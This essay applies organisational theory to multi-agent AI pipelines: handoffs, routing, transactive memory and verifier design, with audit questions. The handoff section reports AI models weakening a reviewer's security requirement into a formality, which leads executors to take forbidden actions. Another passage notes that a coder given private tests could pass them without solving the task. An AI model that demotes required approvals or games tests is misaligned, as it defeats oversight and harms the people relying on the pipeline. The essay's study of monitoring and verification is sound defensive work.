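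Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, finds a confusion in the doctrine. Suppose one teller knows of a withdrawal of $5,500, another knows of a second withdrawal of $5,500 by the same customer, and a third employee knows the reporting rule. Pooling their knowledge gives the bank three facts, but somebody still has to work out a fourth, that the bank must file a report. If courts count every conclusion that follows from the pooled facts as the company's knowledge, they treat companies as perfect reasoners, as the logicians' definition of distributed knowledge does, but if they count none, the doctrine adds almost nothing.

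Diamantis proposes two considerations for deciding which conclusions to count: what it would have cost the company to run a system that drew the conclusion, and whether similar companies have such systems. An engineer can ask the same about a pipeline. The first consideration counts against the Price pipeline, because the generator was missing only one short chunk, and supplying it would have added little to the cost of running the pipeline.

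### Requirements that turn into suggestions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to reproduce something close to the eve of the Challenger launch in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, a company wants to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. The first model call, a reviewer with the full record, notices this and says the summary must not go out. A second call writes a handoff, and a third, the executor, picks an action without seeing the policy. In one example, the second call described the approval as a formality in the handoff, and the executor asked to send the summary.

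The researchers kept the permissions fixed and confirmed that the reviewer had caught the problem in all 1,296 runs, so any loss happened later. The handoff stated the requirement in full in the control runs, while in the others the writer had to produce the handoff under one of several kinds of pressure. The table gives the main results and the closest parallel from NASA, which Sun and colleagues do not discuss.

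| What happens to the requirement | Parallel at NASA | Handoffs that weakened or lost it | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: the handoff states it in full | None | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: the handoff leaves the approval for someone to settle later | A Thiokol manager's last objections were to go forward only as advice | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence: the handoff repeats that the risk is low | Reviews noted another instance, not of concern | 76.4% | 33.3% |
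| Multihop compression: several summaries shorten it in turn | Later reviews referred back to the figures from 1984 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation: the existing plan comes first | Mulloy worried about having to wait until April | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: a past case stands in for permission | Mulloy cited 24 launches without a temperature rule | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that keeps the record's structure | None | 27.8% | 0% |

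Repeated summaries damaged the most handoffs, but ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because an executor might still be cautious when a requirement is garbled, but treats a note that someone will deal with it later as permission to continue.

Compression that kept the record's structure did much better than ordinary compression. A requirement may be easier to fit into a field than an understanding of the work, which could explain why fixed formats did not improve handoffs in tests that measured how well a successor did the task.

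The rates do not measure how often ordinary pipelines lose warnings. Sun and colleagues deliberately applied the pressures, in invented office tasks. Their executor also followed a policy of trusting the handoff and treating caveats as no obstacle, which makes a weakened requirement more dangerous than it might otherwise be. Results varied widely between models. With GPT-5.4-mini, 22.7% of handoffs weakened the requirement and no run ended in a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its reasoning mode, 64.8% of handoffs weakened the requirement and 58.3% of runs ended in a forbidden action. The damage does not seem to be an artefact of the scoring, because five other models, judging a sample of handoffs without knowing their origin, largely agreed on which were intact and which were damaged.

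The researchers then took 64 handoffs from runs without a repair and gave each to two executors, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers inserted the full requirement (that the action must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do meanwhile), the rate fell to zero. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the statement that the action must stop also reduced the rate to zero. Adding only the missing approval left it at 73.4%, which suggests that a handoff is a weak warning if it names the problem without saying that work must stop.

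The executors behaved properly once they had the requirement, so by the test of restoring the evidence, they suffered from structural secrecy. The handoff's writer had the reviewer's finding and demoted it anyway, which looks more like normalised deviance, though it happened in one step rather than over years of safe landings.

A different repair left the 64 handoffs unchanged and added an instruction for the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, and any other component that read them would have had the same problem. An engineer who looked only at final actions would have seen almost nothing wrong. Similarly, shuttles kept landing safely while the reviews included less and less about the O-rings.

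### Where the analogy fails

Production pressure enters a pipeline through the people who write its prompts. Unlike the model calls, they have careers to protect, customers to please and launch dates to meet. They decide whether a prompt mentions a deadline, how long a report may be, and whether a run that stops to ask for approval counts as a success or a failure, so an auditor can look for the pressure in these decisions.

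A model call also doesn't get used to an alarm the way people do, because it has no record of earlier alarms unless the pipeline saves their outcomes and supplies them as precedents. The people who read its alerts can still get used to them, and may raise a threshold until the alerts stop.

A person can press an objection in ways that a component in a fixed workflow can't. Boisjoly showed his managers photographs, and his colleague at the launch site kept arguing after the teleconference ended, though neither succeeded.

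Repair is easier in a pipeline than in a human organisation, however. Sun and colleagues' executors stopped almost every time they received the full requirement, whereas the managers at Marshall spent two hours on the engineers' case and were not persuaded.

### Questions for an auditor

1. Which component or person decides whether a warning goes further, and is that also the component or person the warning is about? If so, add a second route. The booster project decided which booster problems Aldrich heard about.
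2. Who learns of an override? Every waived check should appear in a record that someone other than the person who waived it reads.
3. Which events does the pipeline not log, and who decided that they didn't count? Erosion went unlogged because of how one project classified it.
4. Does each handoff state that an action must stop, what would allow it, who can approve it and what to do meanwhile? The order to stop is the most important of the four.
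5. Does a report cite the evidence or only an earlier report? Follow the references back to a measurement, and check that the measurement covers the present conditions.
6. Can a reader tell "no problem found" from "nobody checked"? Reinartz's question met with silence, and the listeners took it for agreement.
7. How often has someone relaxed a threshold, and on what grounds? New tests are a good reason, but a run of cases in which nothing went wrong is a poor one.
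8. Do old labels survive anywhere? Search prompts, stored summaries and databases for categories that someone has since changed, as with 1R.
9. What in the prompts or the scoring rewards finishing over stopping? Remove the deadline from a prompt and see whether the handoffs change.
10. Does a planted warning get through? Put an unmet requirement into a source document, run the pipeline with its usual prompts, and read every handoff, even if the final action is safe. Then run it again with the requirement attached word for word to each handoff. If only the second run stops, the warning got lost on the way, and the handoffs from the first run show where.

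## Keeping a record of which component knows what

Before the Challenger launch, people in one unit had little idea what people in another had found. Couples and small teams often do better, because each member knows roughly what the others know. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, a shared system for encoding, storing and retrieving information. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) gives the example of a blackout in which one partner doesn't know where the candles are but can ask the other.

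They compare human groups with computers that share memory. Some computers simply read from and write to the same store. People can't do this because nothing connects their brains, so they work more like separate computers that each keep a directory, a short record of what the others hold. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, names the processes that such a group needs:

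- directory updating, which means learning who knows what;
- information allocation, which means giving new information to the member who should hold it;
- retrieval coordination, which means using the directory to plan how to find something.

Strangers first use stereotypes to guess what the other person knows. Later, they may agree on who looks after a subject (one partner does the bills), notice who is better at it, or notice who heard some news first or most recently. A pipeline could fill its directory from similar evidence, such as the roles in its prompts, each agent's past success, and a log of which agent opened which file.

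### What the experiments with people found

Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together, and paired members of the others with strangers from different couples. Each pair studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food, history and television, without talking. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects and gave the others no such instructions. Afterwards, each person wrote down alone what they remembered, and the pair scored a point for every item that either partner recalled.

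| | No assigned subjects | Assigned subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Without instructions, couples did better than strangers, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Instructions did clearer harm, as assigning subjects cut the couples' score by about a quarter. Wegner and colleagues had predicted this because they expected each partner to follow the new plan at some moments and old habits at others, so that both would learn some items and neither would learn others. An engineer who gives an orchestrator a new division of labour, but leaves the old one in the subagents' prompts, risks the same gaps and duplicates. The experiment provides little evidence about retrieval, because the partners never asked each other anything.

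Experiments on work teams tested whether people must work together to learn about one another's skills. In 1995 Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote found that groups of students who had trained together to assemble a radio made fewer errors a week later than groups whose members had trained separately. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky later gave people who had trained separately a written account of one another's skills, and their groups did about as well as those that had trained together. This is encouraging for pipelines, because a router usually has only a written description of each component.

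Researchers often measure transactive memory in working teams with a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. It asks members about specialisation (whether each has knowledge that the others lack), credibility (whether they trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (whether they work together smoothly). The scores are indirect evidence, since a team may work smoothly without much idea of each member's knowledge, and Lewis and Herndon (2011) discuss how far such measures match the concept. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* suggests checking whether the directory of who knows what is accurate, whether members share it, and whether they act on it. That paper is about human groups, but accuracy is easier to check in software, where an engineer can compare each tool's description with what the tool does.

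In the computer simulations in *The Contingent Effects of Transactive Memory*, groups worked faster and made better decisions when members knew who knew what. Decision quality improved more in small groups, while speed improved more in large groups and in groups whose tasks or knowledge changed quickly. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems* (Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues, 2021) reviews 64 studies and concludes that these systems form when members communicate about their expertise. Subagents that work in isolation don't do this, so someone has to write them a directory of which subagent knows what.

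### How the directory of a pipeline goes wrong

In a pipeline, the directory consists mostly of tool descriptions and the list of destinations in the router's prompt. An orchestrator allocates information when it writes a subagent's prompt, and a router coordinates retrieval when it picks a destination for a question.

Suppose a law firm splits the collection behind the Price pipeline into two indexes, one for criminal judgments and one for civil judgments. The router reads a one-line description of each and chooses one.

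| Fault | Process | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale directory | Directory updating | An engineer moves criminal appeals out of the civil index, but its description still lists them | Compare each description with a fresh sample of the contents |
| Misdescribed tool | Directory updating | The description has always promised judgments from every court, but the index covers only one | Ask the tool questions that it should be able to answer by its description |
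| No holder | Information allocation | The rule for each index leaves a mixed case to the other, so neither gets it | Search every store for recent documents |
| Wrong holder | Retrieval coordination | The descriptions are right, but the router sends a question about Torres's sentence to the civil index | Send the question to every index |
| Holder nobody asks | Retrieval coordination | A third index, of sentencing records, works well but is missing from the router's list | Count the requests that each holder receives |

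A request to the wrong index usually doesn't produce an error message. Similarity search returns the nearest chunks however far away they are, so the generator receives eight chunks about civil disputes and may answer that the firm has no record of Torres. An engineer can locate the fault by sending the question to every index. If one returns the sentence, the pipeline held the fact, and the engineer can then check that index's description. If the description is wrong, correcting it and rerunning the router shows whether it caused the mistake. If the description is accurate, the error was in the router's choice of index.

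Directories of people's expertise tend to go stale because busy people stop maintaining them. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, calls this the main reason they have not spread beyond small, stable teams. Some companies use expert-finding software that works out who knows what from email records and document authorship. Engineers could similarly regenerate an index's description whenever its contents change. Teams that work apart also give different names to the same thing, so a search can fail even when someone has the answer. Sundaresan's proposed system groups synonyms and keeps only routing information on its central server, leaving the knowledge with each employee's AI assistant. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not measured whether it helps.

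### Giving each agent what it needs

To allocate information well, an orchestrator has to work out what each subagent needs as well as what it knows. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on this. Each of its 110 scenarios contains two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on writing prompts, which may help the orchestrator but is no use to any subagent. The model has to give every role exactly the pieces it needs. In one version of the task it lists the pieces for each role, and in the other it writes the subagents' prompts.

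On average, the models got 17.2% of the tasks completely right. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by two GPT-5.6 models with 42.7% and 35.7%. Anthropic's best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, got 31.4%. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual decisions, because one mistake fails the whole response. A scenario with four roles and ten pieces of information requires 40 decisions, so a model that made each one correctly 98% of the time would pass only about 45% of them.

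In the listing task, models gave an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario to roles that shouldn't have had them (0.5 for GPT-5.5). Some of these mistakes would do real damage. For example, a coder who receives the private tests meant for the reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Models also left out background that several roles needed, omitting it for 12% to 39% of the roles that produce work and 17% to 45% of the reviewers, depending on how the roles were arranged. Sometimes a model put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself.

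Some models seem able to tell what each role needs but lose track of it while writing. Claude Fable 5 passed 38.6% of the listing tasks but only 24.1% of the writing tasks, whereas GPT-5.5 did better at writing. Paraphrasing may account for part of the difference, because the scoring program searches for distinctive phrases from the original text and can reject a good rewording. Sun, Ren and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves. They never ran the subagents, so their results don't show how often a faulty prompt leads to a wrong answer.

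### What a bad choice of model costs

Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, measured the effect of replacing a router with random choice. At each step, their router picks one of 26 roles and then one of five open-weight models. It converts the written description of each model into a vector m, and the state of the work so far, together with the chosen role, into a vector u. The probability of choosing a model is then

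P(m) = exp(u · m) / Σ exp(u · m′)

where the sum runs over all five models. A good match between the description and the current need makes the dot product u · m larger and the choice more likely. Other trained parts, called gates, decide which earlier steps to store and which of them to show the next agent. The name "gated-memory routing" comes from these gates.

The system averaged 77.73% on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, compared with 75.29% for the best rival. The researchers then disabled one part at a time.

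| Version | GSM-Hard (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.55% | 89.84% |
| Random role | 68.37% | 85.94% |
| Random model | 56.53% | 71.88% |
| No memory gates | 67.99% | 83.59% |

Choosing the model at random lowered scores by 14.0 points in mathematics and 18.0 in programming. These drops measure the effect of having no directory, not how often the trained router makes mistakes. They also depend on the five models differing widely in ability. Working alone on GSM-Hard, the weakest got 25.85% right and the best 64.58%.

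Using the largest model at every step requires no directory and avoids most of this loss. This was the strongest alternative, scoring 68.75% on GSM-Hard, less than two points below the full system. The larger benefit of routing was lower cost, with the full system costing 31.9% less than this alternative on HumanEval. The five models date from 2024, and a pool of current models might be more evenly matched.

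An engineer can measure a router's own errors by sending each test question to every holder as well as through the router. If h is the share of questions that at least one holder can answer, and r is the share of those that the router sends to a holder that can, then

accuracy = h × r

provided that one holder answers each question alone. For example, if h is 90% and r is 80%, the pipeline gets 72% right. If the best single holder gets 75% right by itself, the router is making the pipeline less accurate and has to justify itself by saving money. Tool selection by agents is less forgiving because it happens many times in a run. An agent that picks the right tool 95% of the time makes ten correct choices in a row in only about 60% of runs, although it can often recover from a wrong one.

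### Systems that write down who knows what

*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoThinker, a system that includes a written directory. Six agents work on the same problem in different thinking styles for three rounds. After each round, another model call, the memory manager, writes a summary with three parts: a directory of what each agent contributed, the points they agree on, and the questions still open. In the next round, each agent reads this summary, its own last answer and the answers of three others.

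The summary raised Qwen3-30B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 76.41 to 81.87, but lowered GPT-5-Nano's from 62.36 to 55.97 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 58.37 to 57.15. Shang and colleagues found that the GPT models often declined to give their intermediate reasoning, which left the memory manager little to summarise. They tested the summary only as a whole, so we can't tell what the directory contributed. It probably mattered little here, since the agents ran on the same model and read the same problem. A directory is more useful when agents hold different documents or tools.

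Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, built LLMA-Mem for teams of agents that work through a long series of tasks. It stores past runs, general strategies drawn from them, and a transactive memory with a profile of each agent. The profile lists the agent's specialities, estimated skill at each type of task, past collaborators and success rate. The system also records which combinations of agents suit which tasks, and it uses all this information when it divides up a task.

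LLMA-Mem beat a team without memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type, usually by one to three points on a 100-point scale and once by 5.92. Wu and colleagues did not test the transactive part separately, so most of the benefit may come from the stored strategies. They also did not check for outdated entries. An agent's success rate is its total successes divided by its total tasks, so it is slow to reflect changes in performance. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of its first 100 tasks and then fails ten in a row because its database is down. Its rate falls only to 82% (90 of 110), and the system might keep sending it work. Counting only recent tasks would expose the problem sooner.

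In a comparison on coding tasks, agents with private memories scored 49.43, agents that shared one memory scored 48.62, and agents with a mixture of the two scored 46.92. Wu and colleagues suggest that experience recorded by agents in one role confused agents in other roles. The gap between private and shared memory is too small to settle which is better.

### Whether a shared store is transactive memory

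*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "transactive memory" to a shared collection of successful runs. Agents based on more than 30 different models contribute to it and retrieve from it. The software splits each run into five-step segments and files each segment under the situation where it began. An agent working on a task can search for similar situations and see what another agent did next.

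Kim and colleagues tested the store on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

| Version | ALFWorld: tasks solved | ALFWorld: average steps | WebArena: tasks solved | WebArena: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Similarity search | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Best reranker for that benchmark | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

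The improvement on ALFWorld is large. On WebArena, it amounts to solving about two more of the 88 test tasks, and that gain disappeared with one of the three rerankers. Runs from other types of task also helped on ALFWorld. Agents that could retrieve only such runs still solved 59.9% of tasks.

This is useful shared memory, but it isn't transactive memory in Wegner's sense. All the agents use the same memory bank, an arrangement that Wegner and colleagues said humans can't have. An agent doesn't need to know that the other agents exist, let alone which of them is good at what. Lewis and Herndon define a transactive memory system as a shared division of cognitive labour, which is missing here because Kim and colleagues spread the training tasks evenly over the agents instead of assigning them by expertise.

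The best counterargument is that the store does keep a record of its contributors. The rerankers use facts about the agent that produced each run, including its benchmark scores, and Kim and colleagues found that this information helped predict which runs would be useful. It resembles credibility, one of the things Lewis's questionnaire measures, but it concerns an agent's general ability more than what the agent knows. Retrieved runs also helped whether their producer was weaker or stronger than the agent using them. Three producers supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, yet the remaining 31 accounted for 31.8% of what agents retrieved. How well a run fitted the situation apparently mattered most.

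Wegner thought that things other than people could be holders. In his later work on the internet, he found that people remember where facts are and how to get to them, as Bloom reports in *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. By that standard, an agent that knows when to consult the store has a directory with a single entry.

The errors an engineer looks for depend on whether the pipeline uses one shared store or a directory. With one shared store, a question can't go to the wrong component, so a missing fact is a retrieval problem that engineers can locate by measuring recall at each stage. A directory becomes necessary when privacy rules keep data apart or when agents have different tools. Some of the difficulty then moves from retrieval to routing, because a question has to reach the right component before anything can search there.

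### A fact that no question reaches

Suppose the firm's sentencing index records Torres's four-year sentence, but the router's list omits the index. The fact is recoverable, since an engineer could open the index and read it, but the pipeline can't use it. Among theories of group knowledge, only the logicians' definition clearly implies that the pipeline knows the fact, and only if the index counts as a member of the group. Bird asks whether information can play a role in the group's decisions, and this fact can't. For Hiller and Randall, the pipeline lacks a working structure for retrieving the fact.

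Their Pi Society is close to this case because its list of members is a directory in Wegner's sense, and the society stops knowing its digits when someone destroys the list. If Hiller and Randall are right, an engineer who deletes a line from a router's prompt can remove knowledge from a pipeline without touching any document. If a subagent holds the fact, and models can know things, then the subagent still knows it, just as a partner still knows where the candles are when nobody asks. The hidden-profile tests showed that agents seldom ask for facts that others haven't mentioned, so the fact may well stay with the subagent.

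Often only some questions fail to reach the component that holds the answer. In the hospital pipeline, for example, questions that name a patient go to the offline model. If the hospital's drug database is online, the pipeline can report whether two drugs are safe together, but not whether a named patient can take both. Whether the pipeline knows about the drugs therefore depends on the question, and an engineer who tested only general questions would never find the gap.

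Before saying that a pipeline would never send a question to the right holder, an engineer should try several wordings, with and without details that might affect the route. The pipeline may also reach the right holder through a fallback. If it queries the remaining holders whenever the first one returns nothing useful, a wrong directory entry makes the search slower and more expensive but doesn't put the fact out of reach. The fallback must be able to recognise a useless result reliably and must include holders missing from the router's list.

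## Placing a verifier where it can see the error

A fallback can recover from a misrouted question only if some component detects that the result is useless. That component is a verifier, whatever the engineers call it. Like the crews Hutchins studied, a verifier needs two versions of a fact that could differ, and its inputs determine whether it has them.

*Veritas* (2026), which describes software that writes verifiers for agent tasks, includes a verifier's possible inputs in its definition. A verifier may receive the agent's messages and tool calls, and the files and data from before and after the run. It returns pass, fail or no verdict. The benchmark states in advance which inputs the verifier will get, and a verifier that tries to read anything else can't run. Without such a rule, people can easily ask a verifier whether an answer is correct when its inputs only let it check whether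 the answer matches some passages.

### Three placements

The verifier that needs the fewest resources reads what the generator read. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) gives a prompt for such a verifier, which receives the question, the passages and a draft answer, and must not search or use outside knowledge. It scores how far the passages support the draft, how strongly anything contradicts it, what share of the necessary facts still lacks support, and how uncertain a careful reader would be. *SURE-RAG* (2026) instead uses three labels (supported, refuted and insufficient). It judges the passages as a set, because one passage can look convincing while another that the answer needs is missing.

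Such a verifier should reject the answer about Price and Torres, because the question names two defendants and the five chunks give the sentence of only one. But suppose an appeal court had cut Price's sentence from eight years to three, and the rule after reranking discards the chunk reporting the appeal. The remaining chunks give Price eight years and Torres four. The generator answers "Price", and the verifier approves this wrong answer because the chunks support it and nothing seems to be missing. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes the same limit in a checker of this type, which can pass an error that the context consistently supports and reject a true statement that the context omits.

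A verifier with its own search could find the appeal. It would only need to repeat the original search and read all eight chunks, because the retriever had found the right one. If the retriever had missed it, the verifier would need a new query, such as whether a court had changed Price's sentence. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates evidence that a retriever can't reach from evidence that the search never requests. On a set of questions that each need several facts, keeping a running list of unanswered sub-questions cut the failures from missing evidence by 39% with one embedding model (382 to 234) and 28% with another (383 to 274). The retriever and the documents stayed the same, so the improvement came from better queries. A verifier that searches the same index would probably still miss some evidence, even with better queries.

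A verifier that reads the complete trace has both the retriever's eight chunks and the generator's five, so it can find the appeal without searching. It can also detect that an agent never opened a page it had listed.

| Placement | What it can catch | What it can't catch | Cost in the Price pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same context as the generator | Claims that the chunks don't support; gaps that the question makes obvious | Evidence that an earlier component dropped or missed, if the remaining chunks look complete | One model call on five chunks, or about 640 tokens |
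| Its own retrieval | Also dropped or missed evidence, if a new query reaches it | Evidence that the index can't return | Calls to write queries, a search for each, and up to 1,024 tokens of chunks per search |
| The complete trace | Also evidence that one component had and a later one lost; skipped steps | Evidence that no component retrieved | One model call on eight chunks, or about 1,024 tokens |

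Giving the verifier the complete trace takes little extra compute in this pipeline, since it adds only three short chunks to the prompt. For agents it may take more compute than any other option, because the trace of a half-finished software repair can run to tens of thousands of characters.

None of the three can supply a fact that the documents lack. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose software rejects any quotation that doesn't match the cited article word for word, ignoring differences in punctuation. All 1,769 quotations in one test passed, but in 22 of 132 cases the quotations weren't enough to support the right answer, mostly because the articles left out a step of the procedure.

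### How many errors get through

Suppose 10% of a pipeline's answers are wrong, and a verifier misses one wrong answer in five, independently of what caused the error. Then 2% of all answers are wrong and get through. Now suppose half the errors come from evidence that neither the generator nor the verifier received. However good the verifier is, at least 5% remain. It also misses a fifth of the other half, so the total is 6%. In general,

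errors left = w × (b + (1 − b) × m)

where w is the share of wrong answers, b the share of those errors that the verifier's inputs can't reveal, and m the share of the rest that it misses.

| Arrangement, with w = 10% and b = 50% | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One verifier that misses one visible error in five | 6% |
| Two such verifiers, erring independently | 5.2% |
| A perfect verifier with the same inputs | 5% |
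| One verifier that misses one in five but receives the missing evidence | 2% |

Adding a second verifier with the same inputs lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, while giving the first verifier better inputs lowers it by four. Verifiers also reject right answers. If the verifier wrongly rejected one right answer in twenty, the pipeline would lose right answers equal to 4.5% of its total output in order to stop wrong answers equal to 4%.

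A cautious verifier may reject an answer because the evidence looks thin, without identifying what is missing. Rejecting the answer is safer than approving it, but the user still doesn't get a right one. Leung and colleagues' classifier assigned 560 of their pipeline's 832 errors to the stages before the generator. If those labels were right, a verifier with the generator's context could at best have turned these errors into refusals, leaving 18% of the 3,108 questions without a right answer.

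### Before, during and after a run

A verifier's evidence also depends on when it checks. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing methods on three states of evidence. Before a run, an auditor has only the declared plan, tools and permissions. During the run it has a growing part of the trace, and afterwards it has the whole trace.

The scores use different measures. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults that the method finds. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

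| State | Question | Data | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which permissions does the task not need? | 1,187 configurations | F1 0.601, by flagging everything | F1 0.695 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 376 coding runs | AUC 0.483 | AUC 0.818 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 660 customer-service runs | AUC 0.498 | AUC 0.645 |
| After | Did the run fail? | The same coding runs | AUC 0.483 | AUC 0.850 |
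| After | Did the run fail? | The same customer-service runs | AUC 0.498 | AUC 0.665 |
| After | Which step broke the run? | 126 failed runs | 11.9% right | 45.2% right |

The scores during a run are averages over four points, from a quarter of the way through to the end. The 0.850 score comes from a detector whose score depends heavily on its random starting values, and a steadier detector scored 0.828.

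Most rows differ in more than the evidence, so they can't show how much a fuller record helps. The early-warning test can, because it applies the same methods to longer and longer portions of the same runs. One detector, which used the size of a run and the links between its steps, scored 0.742 on the first quarter of each coding run and 0.804 on the whole run. But failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and a flexible formula that used size alone scored 0.794 at the quarter mark. That formula can't serve as a live alarm, because an engineer doesn't know when a quarter of a run has passed.

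Seeing the complete trace doesn't guarantee that a verifier will find the error either. When asked which step broke a failed run, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label 45.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues ran the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 outside the main comparison, and they scored between 45.2% and 50%.

In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission the task needed was always listed first. A rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest got a perfect score without using the permissions' names. Engineers who test a verifier by planting errors should check that no similarly crude rule can find them.

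### Different models, same mistakes

The 2% in the example depends on the verifier erring independently. Using a different model as the verifier doesn't guarantee this, because models share many of their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

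Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven families were tested on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected under independence. Their vote was hardly more accurate than the best single model.

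Newer models are more accurate without being more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two models are each wrong on a share p of the items, the chance that one is wrong where the other is wrong is

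p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, this is about 0.6. A verifier this similar to its generator would miss about three errors in five, so 6% of answers in the example would still be wrong even if the verifier had all the evidence. The three models were comparing responses, not checking answers against documents, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a verifier would miss.

There is some evidence that a verifier helps more when it comes from a different model family than the solver. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepted with the accuracy of all the solver's answers. The gain in accuracy was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the solver and verifier came from different families. Stronger models were also more likely to accept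 wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models also made more mistakes. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the vote's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone reached 93.3%.

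In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper takes this to mean that the collective "knows" the answer but no vote recovers it. That interpretation is too generous, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer about 99% of the time.

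### Verifiers that miss omissions

Sometimes a verifier has all the evidence and still misses what an answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one error, and had the verifier score each note against the whole transcript. Guessing would score the flawed note lower in 50% of pairs. Across eight designs, the verifier did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

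In practice, a verifier gets a single note without a correct version to compare it with. Among the designs that gave a numerical score, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones. Rewording the prompt or asking eight times made little difference. A likely reason is that "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check.

Fox and colleagues did better by first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. A pipeline of separate calls flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the perfect ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note, or a third when the work on one consultation is spread over several notes. Both still missed most omissions. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning. The researchers repeated two of them with a Gemini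 model, and one flagged about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so the weakness varies between models.

The same method suits the Price pipeline. The verifier can check what sentences Price and Torres each received, whether a court later changed either one, and which chunk answers each question. These checks replace the general question of whether the evidence is complete.

### Reading the draft first

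A verifier normally reads the generator's draft together with the evidence, and Hutchins's early computer simulations suggest that the order in which it reads them matters. In *The social organization of distributed cognition* (1991), he simulated interpreters with different information influencing one another. Each interpreter was a small network of linked ideas, in which compatible ideas strengthened each other and incompatible ones weakened each other. Each network tended to settle on one interpretation and then resist evidence against it.

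*The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, an excerpt from *Cognition in the Wild* that a blog reposted in 2020, reports that the networks could reach different interpretations when they worked alone if they differed in their connections, evidence or starting state. When they communicated, the group could be more biased than any of its members. As Hutchins made communication more persuasive, the networks rushed in groups to one interpretation or another and then barely responded to new evidence.

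Hutchins also gave one network the authority to decide. If it heard nothing from the others, their wider search was wasted. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*, also from the book, explains that if it heard from all of them while they stayed isolated from one another, it followed the overall weight of their evidence. *Demographics of Conceptual Space*, another excerpt, describes groups that work separately at first, to produce different interpretations, and then together, to expose each one to evidence against it.

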